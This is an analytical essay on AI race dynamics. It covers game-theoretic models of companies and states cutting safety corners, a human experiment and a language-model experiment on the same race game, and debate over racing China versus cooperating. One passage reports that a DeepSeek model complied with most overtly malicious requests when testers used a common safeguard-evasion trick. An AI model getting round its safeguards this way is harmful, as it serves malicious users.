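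Suppose each company picks one policy for the whole race. Two careful companies tie and get 50 + 9 × 1 = 59 points each. Two companies that cut corners also tie, with 50 + 9 × 2 = 68 points each, but keep only 68 × (1 − p) on average. A company that cuts corners against a careful rival gets 121.6 × (1 − p) points on average, and the rival gets 5.4.

If p is 0.3, the payoffs are as follows, with company A's points first in each cell.

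| p = 0.3 | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 59, 59 | 5.4, 85.1 |
| A cuts corners | 85.1, 5.4 | 47.6, 47.6 |

A gets more by cutting corners whatever B does. If B is careful, A gets 85.1 by cutting corners and 59 by being careful. If B cuts corners, A gets 47.6 by doing the same and 5.4 by being careful. B faces the same choice, so both cut corners and get 47.6 each, although both could have had 59. This prisoner's dilemma is an equilibrium at the bad outcome, meaning that neither company can do better by changing only its own policy.

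Now let the danger double, so that p is 0.6.

| p = 0.6 | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 59, 59 | 5.4, 48.6 |
| A cuts corners | 48.6, 5.4 | 27.2, 27.2 |

If a company expects its rival to be careful, it now does best by being careful too, earning a payoff of 59 instead of 48.6. But if it expects its rival to cut corners, it does better by cutting corners too, for a payoff of 27.2 instead of 5.4. This is a coordination game with two equilibria, a good one in which both companies are careful and a bad one in which both cut corners.

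Trust can solve the coordination game but not the prisoner's dilemma. When p is 0.3, the companies face a prisoner's dilemma, and one that is certain its rival will be careful still gains 26 points by cutting corners. Someone would have to change the payoffs. A fine of 27 points for cutting corners, for example, would turn the dilemma into a coordination game. When p is 0.6, the companies are already in a coordination game, and being careful is the better choice for a company that is at least 68 per cent confident its rival will be careful too. This threshold falls quickly as the danger grows.

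| p | Each gets if both are careful | Each gets if both cut corners | Cutting corners against a careful rival | Confidence in the rival needed to be careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | No amount is enough |
| 0.3 | 59 | 47.6 | 85.1 | No amount is enough |
| 0.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 68% |
| 0.9 | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 3% |
| 0.95 | 59 | 3.4 | 6.1 | None |

When p is below about 0.132, both companies are better off if both cut corners, so they have no dilemma, although an accident might still hurt people who were not in the race. Racing remains the only equilibrium until p reaches about 0.515, where 121.6 × (1 − p) falls to 59. From there until p reaches about 0.921, where 68 × (1 − p) falls to 5.4, racing and restraint are both stable. Above 0.921, only restraint is stable, because a company does better to be careful even if its rival is not.

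Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* examines trust in a race where two firms advance their technology until each decides to stop for good. Every advance by the leader risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. In the case they study most closely, each firm would like to stop if the other did, but suspects that its rival may be a fanatic who never will. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If trust is moderate, stopping at once and racing until disaster are both equilibria. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

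### The first model of an AI race

The first formal model of an AI race, in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), gave less reason for hope. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

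A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team does not mind who wins if e is 0, but thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth s × e to it. But with n teams it would have won one time in n anyway, and those wins have now become riskier by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

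s = μ / (e × n)

If two teams are bitter enemies (e = 1) and μ is 1, each chooses a safety level of one half, so the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. With μ still at 1, the formulas for the other cases give these risks.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
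| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Friendlier rivals are safer in every column, and here five teams are more dangerous than two. Surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities increases the danger. A team that learns it is weak can win only by taking more risk, and its rivals have to allow for that. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level can be no higher than its lead divided by e, because at any higher level the runner-up would find it worthwhile to cut corners and overtake. A leader that is 0.1 ahead of a bitter enemy (e = 1) therefore chooses a safety level of 0.1.

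In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) replaced the single choice with a race of many rounds, in which players copy whichever strategies earn the most. They found three zones of risk when the final prize is close and cutting corners makes development 1.5 times as fast. If the risk of losing everything is below 0.33, the players earn more when all of them cut corners. If it is above 0.78, careful strategies spread without regulation. Between these values, careful development would be better for everyone, but cutting corners spreads anyway. They concluded that regulators can improve matters only in this middle zone, and that strict rules at low risk would lose benefits. This assumes that regulators know the risk, which is what AI companies and their critics disagree about most.

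### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

In September 2026, Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", meaning slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can keep up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to.

Each firm chooses at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g, which is slower than full speed. As long as the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold, there is no risk of disaster. Once that firm is above the threshold, both firms face a shared hazard, a danger that one competitor creates for everyone. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever one caused it.

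A firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β. In one example, Fudenberg and Koh set α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½. If both firms race, their profits grow at a rate of 2 − 1 = 1. If both pace themselves along the threshold, profits grow half as fast. Racing therefore adds 0.5 to the growth rate, which the firms must weigh against the hazard, the rate at which disasters strike.

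If the hazard is below 0.5, racing is worth it even for the two firms together, and they will not pace for ever. If it is higher, both would prefer to pace, but each must consider what happens if the other does not. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up growth in its own profit of 2 × ½ = 1. It will do so only if the hazard is above 1. In general:

- Only racing is an equilibrium if the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β).
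- Racing and pacing are both equilibria if it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α.
- Pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not if it is above (1 − g)α.

In the middle zone, which has width (1 − g)β, the firms face a coordination game. The zone is wide when each firm's progress hurts the other badly, and it would disappear if firms did not take business from each other.

The next table shows each firm's value as a multiple of its current profit when both start at the threshold. It uses a discount rate of 3, as in the earlier example.

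| Hazard | Both race | Both pace | Which can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.417 | 0.400 | Racing |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.400 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.1 | 0.323 | 0.400 | Pacing |

At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would be worth 16 per cent more if they paced themselves. But Fudenberg and Koh calculate that if a firm with a small lead does this alone, against a rival that never slows down, it loses 1.5 per cent of its value compared with racing from the start. The loss is small, but a firm that cares only about profit will still choose to race.

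In reality, the hazard probably rises with the distance above the threshold. The same rules then apply to an average that Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard. Patience also helps in this case, because patient firms give more weight to the greater dangers later in a race.

Faster safety research makes pacing worthwhile at much lower levels of danger, because firms that pace then lose little growth. If the threshold rises at 0.9 instead of 0.5, the two cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily, some levels of danger still allow a race even when safety advances almost as fast as capabilities.

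Firms that would have slowed down early may refuse to later, because systems already above the threshold remain dangerous during a pause. If the systems are only slightly above it, the firms may stop and let safety catch up. If they are far above it, the wait would be so long and risky that both firms prefer to keep racing and collect what profits they can.

The firms in this model count only their own lost profits. At a hazard of 0.4, a disaster has a 33 per cent chance of striking within one unit of time, and the firms still prefer to race. Below the lower cutoff, the firms would not both gain from restraint, though the public might. They would race even if they trusted each other completely, and only someone representing the public would have a reason to stop them. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took the harm to society into account.

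### What happens when progress is hidden

AI companies use new models internally before they release them, so a rival may not notice for months that a company has sped up. Fudenberg and Koh add this to their model as a fixed lag between building a capability and deploying it. A firm that secretly starts to race gains a lead before its rival can react. Once the rival notices, both race at full speed, but the firm that started first keeps its lead for as long as there are profits to earn.

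With the same figures and a constant hazard of 0.9, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that firms can keep pacing only if the lag is no longer than about 0.61 units of time. At a hazard of 0.6, the limit falls to about 0.09. A short period of secrecy is therefore enough to end cooperation when the danger is moderate. Above the upper cutoff, firms can keep pacing whatever the lag, though both firms racing is also an equilibrium by the looser test that Fudenberg and Koh apply to hidden progress. They suggest that firms could gain by letting an outside evaluator, such as the research group METR, track their unreleased models.

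This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowledge about rivals makes a race more dangerous. But teams in their older model choose a safety level once and cannot react to each other, so they use knowledge of a rival's strength only to judge how much risk they need to take. When firms can react, each knows that its rival will notice and retaliate if it speeds up, so the same knowledge gives both a reason to hold back. Real AI companies can react, so the newer result is the better guide to a race that lasts for years. The older one may still apply to a final sprint that ends before anyone can respond.

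More openness does not always help, even when firms can react to each other. In *Racing to Ruin*, both firms are certain to stop by a definite point if they can observe each other instantly, while very slow detection allows a race that ends only in disaster. But at moderate levels of trust, somewhat faster detection can make things worse at first. Each firm is tempted to wait until it has seen the other stop, because it now loses less by waiting, so neither stops early. Stopping first becomes safe again only when detection is faster still.

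### Two states and superintelligence

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply similar reasoning to two states that could build superintelligence, an AI far better than people at almost all economically important work. Each state either pauses or races. In the model, pausing is completely safe, while racing brings a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if the state wins, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. Two of the team work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

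The most important variable in Roussel and colleagues' model, C, is how bad a state thinks losing control of superintelligence would be, compared with how good it would be to win safely. A state might rather come second than go extinct, so they let a disaster be worse than a hated rival's victory, which Armstrong and colleagues did not.

For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, with a close link between capability and victory, the formulas give cutoffs of about 1.6 and 8.9 for C, the ratio of the harm from losing control to the benefit of winning. If C is below 1.6, each state races whatever the other does. If it is between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if it expects the other to. Above 8.9, each pauses regardless, so a government would stop alone only if it thought losing control would be at least about nine times as bad as winning would be good.

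Competitors have more reason to hold back when chance plays a larger part in who wins. If capability affects the outcome half as strongly, the cutoffs fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because speeding up is less likely to change the result. A smaller prize for coming first also lowers them.

When one state's lead is slightly larger than the advantage a state gets from racing, the leader will pause even against a racing rival once C is above about 1.4, since it will probably win anyway. The laggard keeps racing until C reaches about 3.6. Between these values, the laggard has a chance to overtake because the leader has paused. Above 3.6 both pause, so a mutual pause can be easier to reach when one state has a clear lead than when the two are equal.

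Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see the danger as greater. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the AI safety institutes that followed. These show that concern has spread, but we can't tell from a government's signature whether it puts C at 1 or at 10. The model's results depend heavily on C, which nobody has measured.

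### What people did in the race

Fernández Domingos and Han also tested their race on people. They recruited 471 participants through Prolific, an online platform, and 340 completed the experiment. Each played as a company racing one other participant. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The prize of 100 points was worth £2. Players could see each other's previous choice, progress and accumulated risk.

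The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, and a player's actual risk rose in proportion to how often she cut corners. Players cut corners 64 per cent of the time when the maximum was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more cautious at 90 per cent than at 60, but they were not. Players' appetite for risk, measured with a gambling task, did not predict their behaviour.

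The difference between 64 and 56 per cent is weak evidence that danger makes people careful. The researchers added the 10 per cent group later, and 69 per cent of its members were South African, compared with 23 and 43 per cent in the other groups. The effect of the risk level was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for nationality, age and sex.

The clearest finding was that players copied their opponents. The odds that a player would cut corners more than doubled if the opponent had done so in the previous round. Players who cut corners in the first round were also more likely to do so later.

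The claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, has less support. After a round in which both players had been careful, those further ahead tended to stay careful and those behind tended to cut corners. But this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After a round in which only the player herself had cut corners, the pattern went the other way. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these analyses in advance, and they caution that the associations may not be causal.

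People facing a 90 per cent risk cut corners more than half the time, although 3 per cent confidence in a rival seemed enough to justify care in the earlier table. That figure applies only to companies that choose one policy and keep to it, whereas the participants could change their choice every round. A player who cuts corners only in the first round will beat an always-careful opponent by half a step. In a nine-round race at the 90 per cent level, she takes a risk of only 10 per cent and expects about 99 points, compared with 59 if both players are always careful and tie.

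For this reason, being careful no matter what is never an equilibrium once players can copy each other. Of the four strategies that Fernández Domingos and Han compared, the only stable one at 90 per cent is to start carefully and then copy the opponent's last move. At 10 and 60 per cent, the stable strategies all begin by cutting corners. In this game, rivals could easily exploit a company that promised to be safe whatever they did, but not one that promised to match them.

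### What language models did in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the two-player race and collected 60 records of play from each. The table below compares how often the models cut corners in the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
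| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

People's play varied more than Claude Opus 5's, which the averages don't show. Pham and colleagues found eleven typical patterns of play, which together covered 87 per cent of the records. People showed all eleven, while every record from Claude Opus 5 fell into two. The model almost always cut corners when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and almost never did at 90 per cent. This was much closer to the theory than people's play.

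How much risk a model takes depends largely on its instructions, so it would be a mistake to call Claude cautious and Gemini reckless. When Pham and colleagues told models to act as an executive with a particular attitude to risk, the share of unsafe choices was between 50 and 98 percentage points higher with the boldest description than with the most cautious. A company that let such a model make its decisions would mostly get the attitude to risk it had asked for.

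Some models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues separately tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model, and found that it recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22 per cent of the time and expected payoffs 17 per cent. They did not report the same test for the seven models in the table, all of which are weaker than the best models of late 2026. The experiment is better evidence of how sensitive these systems are to instructions than of how AI would behave in a real race.

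### What the models assume and leave out

All these models assume that the players agree on how great the danger is, and their results depend heavily on that assumption. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, pacing can last at a hazard of 0.6. But if one firm believes the hazard is 0.4, it will expect to gain by racing, even if its rival is acting in good faith. AI companies disagree about the danger by far more than that. Better evidence that the danger is high could therefore encourage restraint as much as better relations between rivals would, while evidence that it is low would encourage racing.

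The experiment with people left out the shared hazard. Only a winner or a tied player could lose everything, so a player who fell behind was safe, whereas an AI disaster would also harm the company in second place. The experiment's rule probably made coming second more attractive than it would be in reality, but it also meant players had no reason to fear an opponent's carelessness.

Fudenberg and Koh's model also leaves out the cost of development. Real companies spend billions on it, and a company that could save that money would have another reason to slow down. But the model also has safety improving at the same speed whatever the firms do. In reality, the leading companies do much of the safety research themselves, often on their newest AI systems, so a pause might slow safety progress as well. If it did, pacing would take longer and require more sacrifice than the model implies.

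Most of the models have two players, but the real race includes at least three American companies and several Chinese ones. The argument in *Racing to Ruin* for stopping when firms can observe each other instantly applies to any number of firms. In practice, each extra competitor makes it more likely that at least one is reckless, secretive or convinced that the danger is small, and one such company can keep the race going.

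The leaders of a company or state can also have interests that differ from those of the whole. Roussel and colleagues point out that American presidents face an election every four years, which may lead them to favour short-term gains over the country's long-term interest. When the danger grows as a race goes on, this impatience makes restraint harder to sustain.

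## The case for winning the race and the case against it

A government could understand all these dangers and still race because it thought losing would be worse. Many American officials and AI executives do think losing would be worse. Whether they are right depends partly on which kind of competition they are in, since people use "competition" to mean three different things.

### Markets, strategic leads and arms races

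In an ordinary market, no company wins for good, because one that loses customers can win them back with a better or cheaper product. This competition lowers prices and widens choice, and a hospital that one supplier refuses to serve can go to another. Amodei points out in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that mobile phones spread through sub-Saharan Africa this way, without philanthropy. But markets serve people who can pay, and a company in a hurry to release a product may test it less.

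In a contest for a lasting strategic lead, a competitor tries to get so far ahead that others can't catch up, and it gains by holding them back as well as by improving its own AI. American controls on chip exports are part of such a contest. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues for tightening them so that the United States and its allies lead by 12 to 24 months. In the future Anthropic hopes for, every leading developer is American and Chinese companies sell to few countries beyond a narrow group of autocracies. In the future it fears, cheap, "good enough" Chinese models run in data centres across the poorer countries.

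A clinic in Kenya might well pay less for AI in the second future, and would have more suppliers. Anthropic worries about the influence Beijing would gain over such countries. That worry is serious, but it is separate from whether Kenyans get affordable AI, and Anthropic would profit from having fewer competitors.

In an arms race, armed forces build weapons against each other. Anthropic reports that the Chinese army already uses DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. The money and chips that go into an arms race make few people richer, and secrecy keeps useful discoveries from civilians. Several centres of power can still protect people, because states that can hurt each other have a reason to avoid war, though they may start one by accident. The same chips, and often the same models, serve all three kinds of competition, so it is easy to mistake evidence about one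 for evidence about another. For example, a Chinese chatbot can take customers from an American one without changing the military balance.

### The argument for racing

The argument for racing has four premises:

1. Someone will soon build AI powerful enough to change the balance of power between states.
2. Whoever builds it first will gain a lasting advantage, perhaps a decisive one.
3. A rival's victory would be worse than one's own.
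4. Racing improves a country's chances by more than enough to make up for the added risk of disaster.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for winning the race in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake." To show how decisive a technological lead can be, he used the Gulf War of 1991, when Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world but the American-led coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours and killed 292 coalition soldiers and between 20,000 and 50,000 Iraqis. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress decades of military research into a few years, so a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive.

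He calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful" because he thinks governments that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see how much they could gain by breaking the treaty. He would rather the democracies had a healthy lead, used part of it for safety at the critical moment, and then enforced safety rules on everyone else.

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines. The American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote this line in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) before arguing against the idea. By May 2026, according to Anthropic, the White House science office had published a memo on distillation, which means training a model on a rival model's answers to copy its abilities.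 The House Foreign Affairs Committee had also unanimously approved a bill against distillation.

### Whether the other side is racing

The first premise gives a country a reason to hurry only if a rival is trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that AGI may be close, but in 2025 they denied that a race for it had begun. Governments were investing little in frontier models, researchers still moved between countries, and many developers published their weights. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no sign that China was racing for AGI in its public statements or known investments. In *Beyond the AI arms race*, Turbov (2026) similarly observes that Washington measures leadership by computing scale and model performance, while Beijing measures it by how deeply AI has entered public services and industry.

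Some of this evidence is out of date. Anthropic says Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors and badly wants to lead. But much of that spending would also make sense for a country that mainly wanted to use AI widely. And a government racing towards a decisive weapon would be unlikely to let its developers keep publishing their model weights, as China does.

Talk of a race can also start one. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) warned that the language of racing is dangerous even if nobody is racing yet. In his 2024 essay, for example, Amodei hoped that democracies would achieve "robust military superiority" and perhaps an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) notes that such statements give China and Russia clear reason to fear for their security. *Against Aschenbrenner*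 argues that *Situational Awareness* likewise helps to create the dangerous world it claims to describe.

Aschenbrenner would reply that China doesn't need American essays to learn that AI matters, since it can see the models and the revenues for itself. He is probably right, but China still has to decide what to do about AI, and its decision will depend partly on what it expects the Americans to do.

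### What being first is worth

On the second premise, Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would be decisive only if it brought a sudden leap in military power and could defeat an enemy's nuclear deterrent. If progress were gradual, rivals would have time to build their own systems or interfere. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI advancing through numbered levels. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but not one at level 29.

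Staying far ahead is also hard because rivals can steal the technology. In 2025, experts generally rated AI companies' security at two or three on a five-point scale, where five would stop the best-resourced state hackers. Aschenbrenner agrees about the danger and thinks China could steal the model weights. Without much better security, some of the gains from an American sprint would go to China.

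The political scientist Jeffrey Ding doubts that being first matters as much as people assume. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that the countries that rose in past industrial revolutions were those that used general-purpose technologies across the whole economy. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemistry, but the United States became the leading economy, and Ding credits the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through American industry. The United States also trained many ordinary mechanical engineers. A century later Japan led in consumer electronics and several kinds of computer chip, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. It didn't, and Ding thinks this was because American businesses adopted computers more widely.

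Ding and Allan Dafoe also studied electricity's effects on armed forces and found that they were broad but slow to arrive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum draw on that work to argue that AI is unlikely to lead quickly to military dominance.

If Ding is right, a government that wants national power should train ordinary engineers and help small firms use AI. These policies would also do a good deal for common prosperity at home, but they wouldn't settle how firms and workers divide the gains. Ding's argument also gives no reason to share the gains with foreigners.

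The advocates reply that AI is different. Anthropic says AI's military uses "will not diffuse slowly", because a regime whose model is better at finding software flaws or choosing targets could use it within weeks. AI may also speed up its own improvement so much that a lead of months becomes overwhelming. Ding's cases can't rule this out, because they are few and all involve technologies that people had to install at human speed. His history seems a good guide to economic strength but a poorer one to hacking, which needs no new factories. Even Anthropic, which thinks model intelligence matters most, acknowledges that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster.

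### Whose victory

Aschenbrenner fears above all that a Chinese victory would be permanent. Past dictators needed soldiers and police who might refuse an order, but robots would not refuse. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where the security services already use facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications against ethnic minorities. Chinese developers also seem less careful. As of 2025, only three of the 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results. When American government testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

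These are good reasons to prefer an American victory to a Chinese one, but an American victory has dangers of its own. Katzke and Futerman argue that a system able to overpower foreign armies would also give the people who control it enormous power over their fellow citizens, and that a secret crash programme would leave voters out. Amodei shares part of this worry. By June 2026 he feared that AI would soon be too capable to be "fully entrusted to either governments or companies", and he proposed banning the use of fully autonomous weapons against Americans at home.

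An official in Beijing can make the same four-part argument with the countries swapped, and she would cite "eternal 1991" as evidence for the third premise. A Brazilian would see another country win in either case.

### Whether a lead makes anyone safer

Aschenbrenner admits that racing is dangerous. He writes that a two-month lead would leave "no margin at all for safety", while a two-year lead could make all the difference. If the American lead is only three months, as public models suggest, the United States is close to the two-month lead he warns about.

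Anthropic wants to widen the gap by stopping chip smuggling, distillation and Chinese use of American chips in foreign data centres. It cites an estimate that stricter controls could leave the United States with 11 times the compute of China's AI sector. But the existing sevenfold American advantage has produced a lead of only three months. Anthropic says Chinese companies have stayed close by evading the controls and copying American models. If so, enforcement might work much better than the record suggests.

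Even if the United States leads China in AI, it may not use that lead to make AI safer. If Anthropic, OpenAI or Google paused for six months to make its systems safe, it would lose ground to the other two, whatever China did. The country could use its lead for safety only if all three slowed down together.

Advocates of winning the race argue that a slower pace might slow safety research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if development runs twice as fast, researchers get half as long with each generation of models. Tests for dangerous abilities are of little use if nobody can stop development when a model fails them. Laws, treaties and public debate also take time, and better models can't speed them up much.

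Racing also risks war. If superintelligence could disable nuclear deterrents, a rival would have reason to attack the data centres where it was being built. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this danger. The rival might not understand what was at stake, but people who argue for racing assume that it does. The project might stay secret, but it would be too large to hide. Or the rival might expect to win, in which case the race is close and nobody can count on victory.

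Safety and winning the race may conflict less than people suppose. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety work affects the race so little that it is unclear whether the work helps or hurts.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise their case by revising the scores a country might give each outcome. The numbers are illustrative, and only their order matters much.

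| | Neither races | It races alone | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As advocates of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner dominates | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

They say that racing stops being the dominant strategy in the third row. It is no longer strictly dominant there, but it still never scores worse than holding back, and it scores better if the rival races. Only the last row changes the decision. In that row, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. Their case therefore depends heavily on cooperation being possible and worth having. They set aside the possibility that a disaster such as human extinction may be much worse than losing, which could strengthen their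 case.

### Winning first and sharing afterwards

Amodei's 2024 proposal combines winning the race with sharing AI's benefits. A coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain, deny chips to its adversaries and gain military superiority. At the same time, it would offer AI's benefits to more and more countries in exchange for their support, until it was in even its adversaries' interest to "give up competing with democracies" and join. He compared this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered civilian nuclear technology abroad. In his 2026 version, members would share chips and help bring AI's benefits to developing countries. Each member would keep authority over its own affairs, and other countries could join once they met the coalition's standards.

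He thinks even the poorest countries could get about half of AI's health benefits within five to ten years of powerful AI. In what he calls a dream scenario, poorer economies grow by 20 per cent a year, which he says would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present output per person in five to ten years. At that rate, his starting figure of $2,000 per person would grow to about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. China's figure is around $13,000, so the region would need at least the full decade, and longer if its population kept growing.

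People outside the coalition have reason to doubt that it would keep its promise. OpenAI gave up its cap on investors' returns, and a state with a decisive military advantage could break its promise even more easily, because no foreign court or army could force it to comply. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, five nuclear powers also agreed to negotiate disarmament in good faith, but all five still have nuclear weapons.

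The losers could believe the promise more easily if the sharing began before the victory, with things the winner can't take back, such as model weights, trained engineers, and chips on the recipients' own soil. The coalition could publish its conditions for joining and let someone other than its leader judge who meets them. Allies could also keep control of something the leader needs, as the Netherlands and Taiwan now do through ASML and TSMC. The losers would believe the promise because these steps would leave the winner less dominant, but a government bent on dominance would refuse them for the same reason.

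The rulers of rival states have a further reason to decline the offer, because Amodei hopes that uncensored AI will help dissidents undermine repressive governments. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* describes his strategy as offering autocracies the benefits of AI to stop them competing, then using the same technology to defeat their censorship. China's leaders could reasonably conclude that accepting would help remove them from power, and keep racing. Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, considers the whole plan contrary to American security interests.

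Ordinary Chinese citizens would lose most from such a refusal, and they don't get to make the decision. Amodei writes of the "dignity and equality that we owe to every human being on earth". If we owe these to everyone, we can't withhold them from people until their rulers give in.

### One project or several

Rivals could also build the most powerful AI together. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that several countries develop it jointly. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) went further, proposing a Multinational AGI Consortium whose members would build the most advanced AI in one shared institution and forbid everyone else to build it.

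If there were a single project with no competitors, engineers could delay a system for a year without losing customers, and no partner would need to fear that another was secretly about to win. If the partners owned the results jointly, they could also agree in advance on how to divide the gains.

The objection to an international project is that it would be a monopoly over something more important than steel or telephones. Customers would have no cheaper rival to turn to. If the project's scientists made a mistake about safety, no independent developer would be working on a different approach. The argument for racing also depends on the assumption that superintelligence would let its owner dominate everyone else. If that is true, an international project could dominate everyone else too. A faction that captured the project would face no rival strong enough to resist it. Countries outside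 the project, or inside it with few votes, would live under the arbitrary power that the fifth standard of common prosperity rules out.

A joint project would be easier to defend if its monopoly covered only the few systems too dangerous for competitors to rush. Many companies could then adapt and sell what the project built, which would preserve much of the price competition. Different bodies could run the project, inspect it and distribute the proceeds, so that capturing one would not give anyone control of the others. But someone would have to decide which systems were too dangerous, and the largest contributors would want that power.

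Katzke and Futerman prefer an agreement that nobody will build superintelligence for now, which would avoid both the race and the monopoly. Ordinary market competition over weaker AI could continue, but everyone would have to wait for any benefits a safe superintelligence might bring.

### A seat for every nation

At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Guterres said that a few states or firms could not govern AI by themselves and that every country should have "a seat at the table", Global Issues reported.

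The American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig spoke at a forum during the same conference, and The Star printed an extract as *Competition alone won't secure the future of AI*. In it, he criticised Alex Karp, the chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, for wanting to move engineers from trivial work to military rivalry with China. Lessig would rather they worked on hunger, disease, climate change and the dangers of AI itself. He praised Chinese open models for letting researchers far beyond a few American companies take part. But he thought open access was not enough, because the risks of advanced AI cross borders and nobody yet knows how to control the technology.

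A seat at international talks on AI gives a country a say, which is worth having even if it brings no money. It also makes it harder for the leading states to write rules that suit only themselves. But most governments at the talks would have no frontier AI to slow down, so even if 190 of them voted for a slowdown, the vote would have no effect if the United States and China ignored it.

Turbov thinks this objection underrates what broad forums can do. He and his colleagues examined 1,041 policy documents from international bodies as different as NATO and the African Union, and found them converging on priorities such as accountability for automated decisions, data protection and help for workers. Their methods vary. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations wants people to know when AI affects a decision about them, while the Asia-Pacific economic forum APEC relies on human officials to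 keep final authority. Turbov argues that governments can accept each other's rules if they protect people equally well, without waiting for a single world law. Forums also set the terms for later agreements. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted voluntary AI principles in 2019, and by 2024 the G20 had endorsed them as a baseline.

But similar wording in policy documents is weak evidence that anyone will behave differently, and Turbov concedes that no single institution has enough authority to govern AI. His best examples are health, farming and flood warnings, where countries gain by working together and nobody has to give up a lead. It is much harder to ask for slower development of a model that might decide a war. The few states and companies that could build one would have to agree, and each would need a reason to trust the others.

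## What makes cooperation between rivals hold

Rivals who expect to meet again can hold each other to an agreement without a court or police force, because each can answer a broken promise by breaking its own. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two tournaments in which computer programs submitted by researchers played the prisoner's dilemma against one another many times. The simplest program, tit for tat, won both. It cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move.

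### When restraint pays

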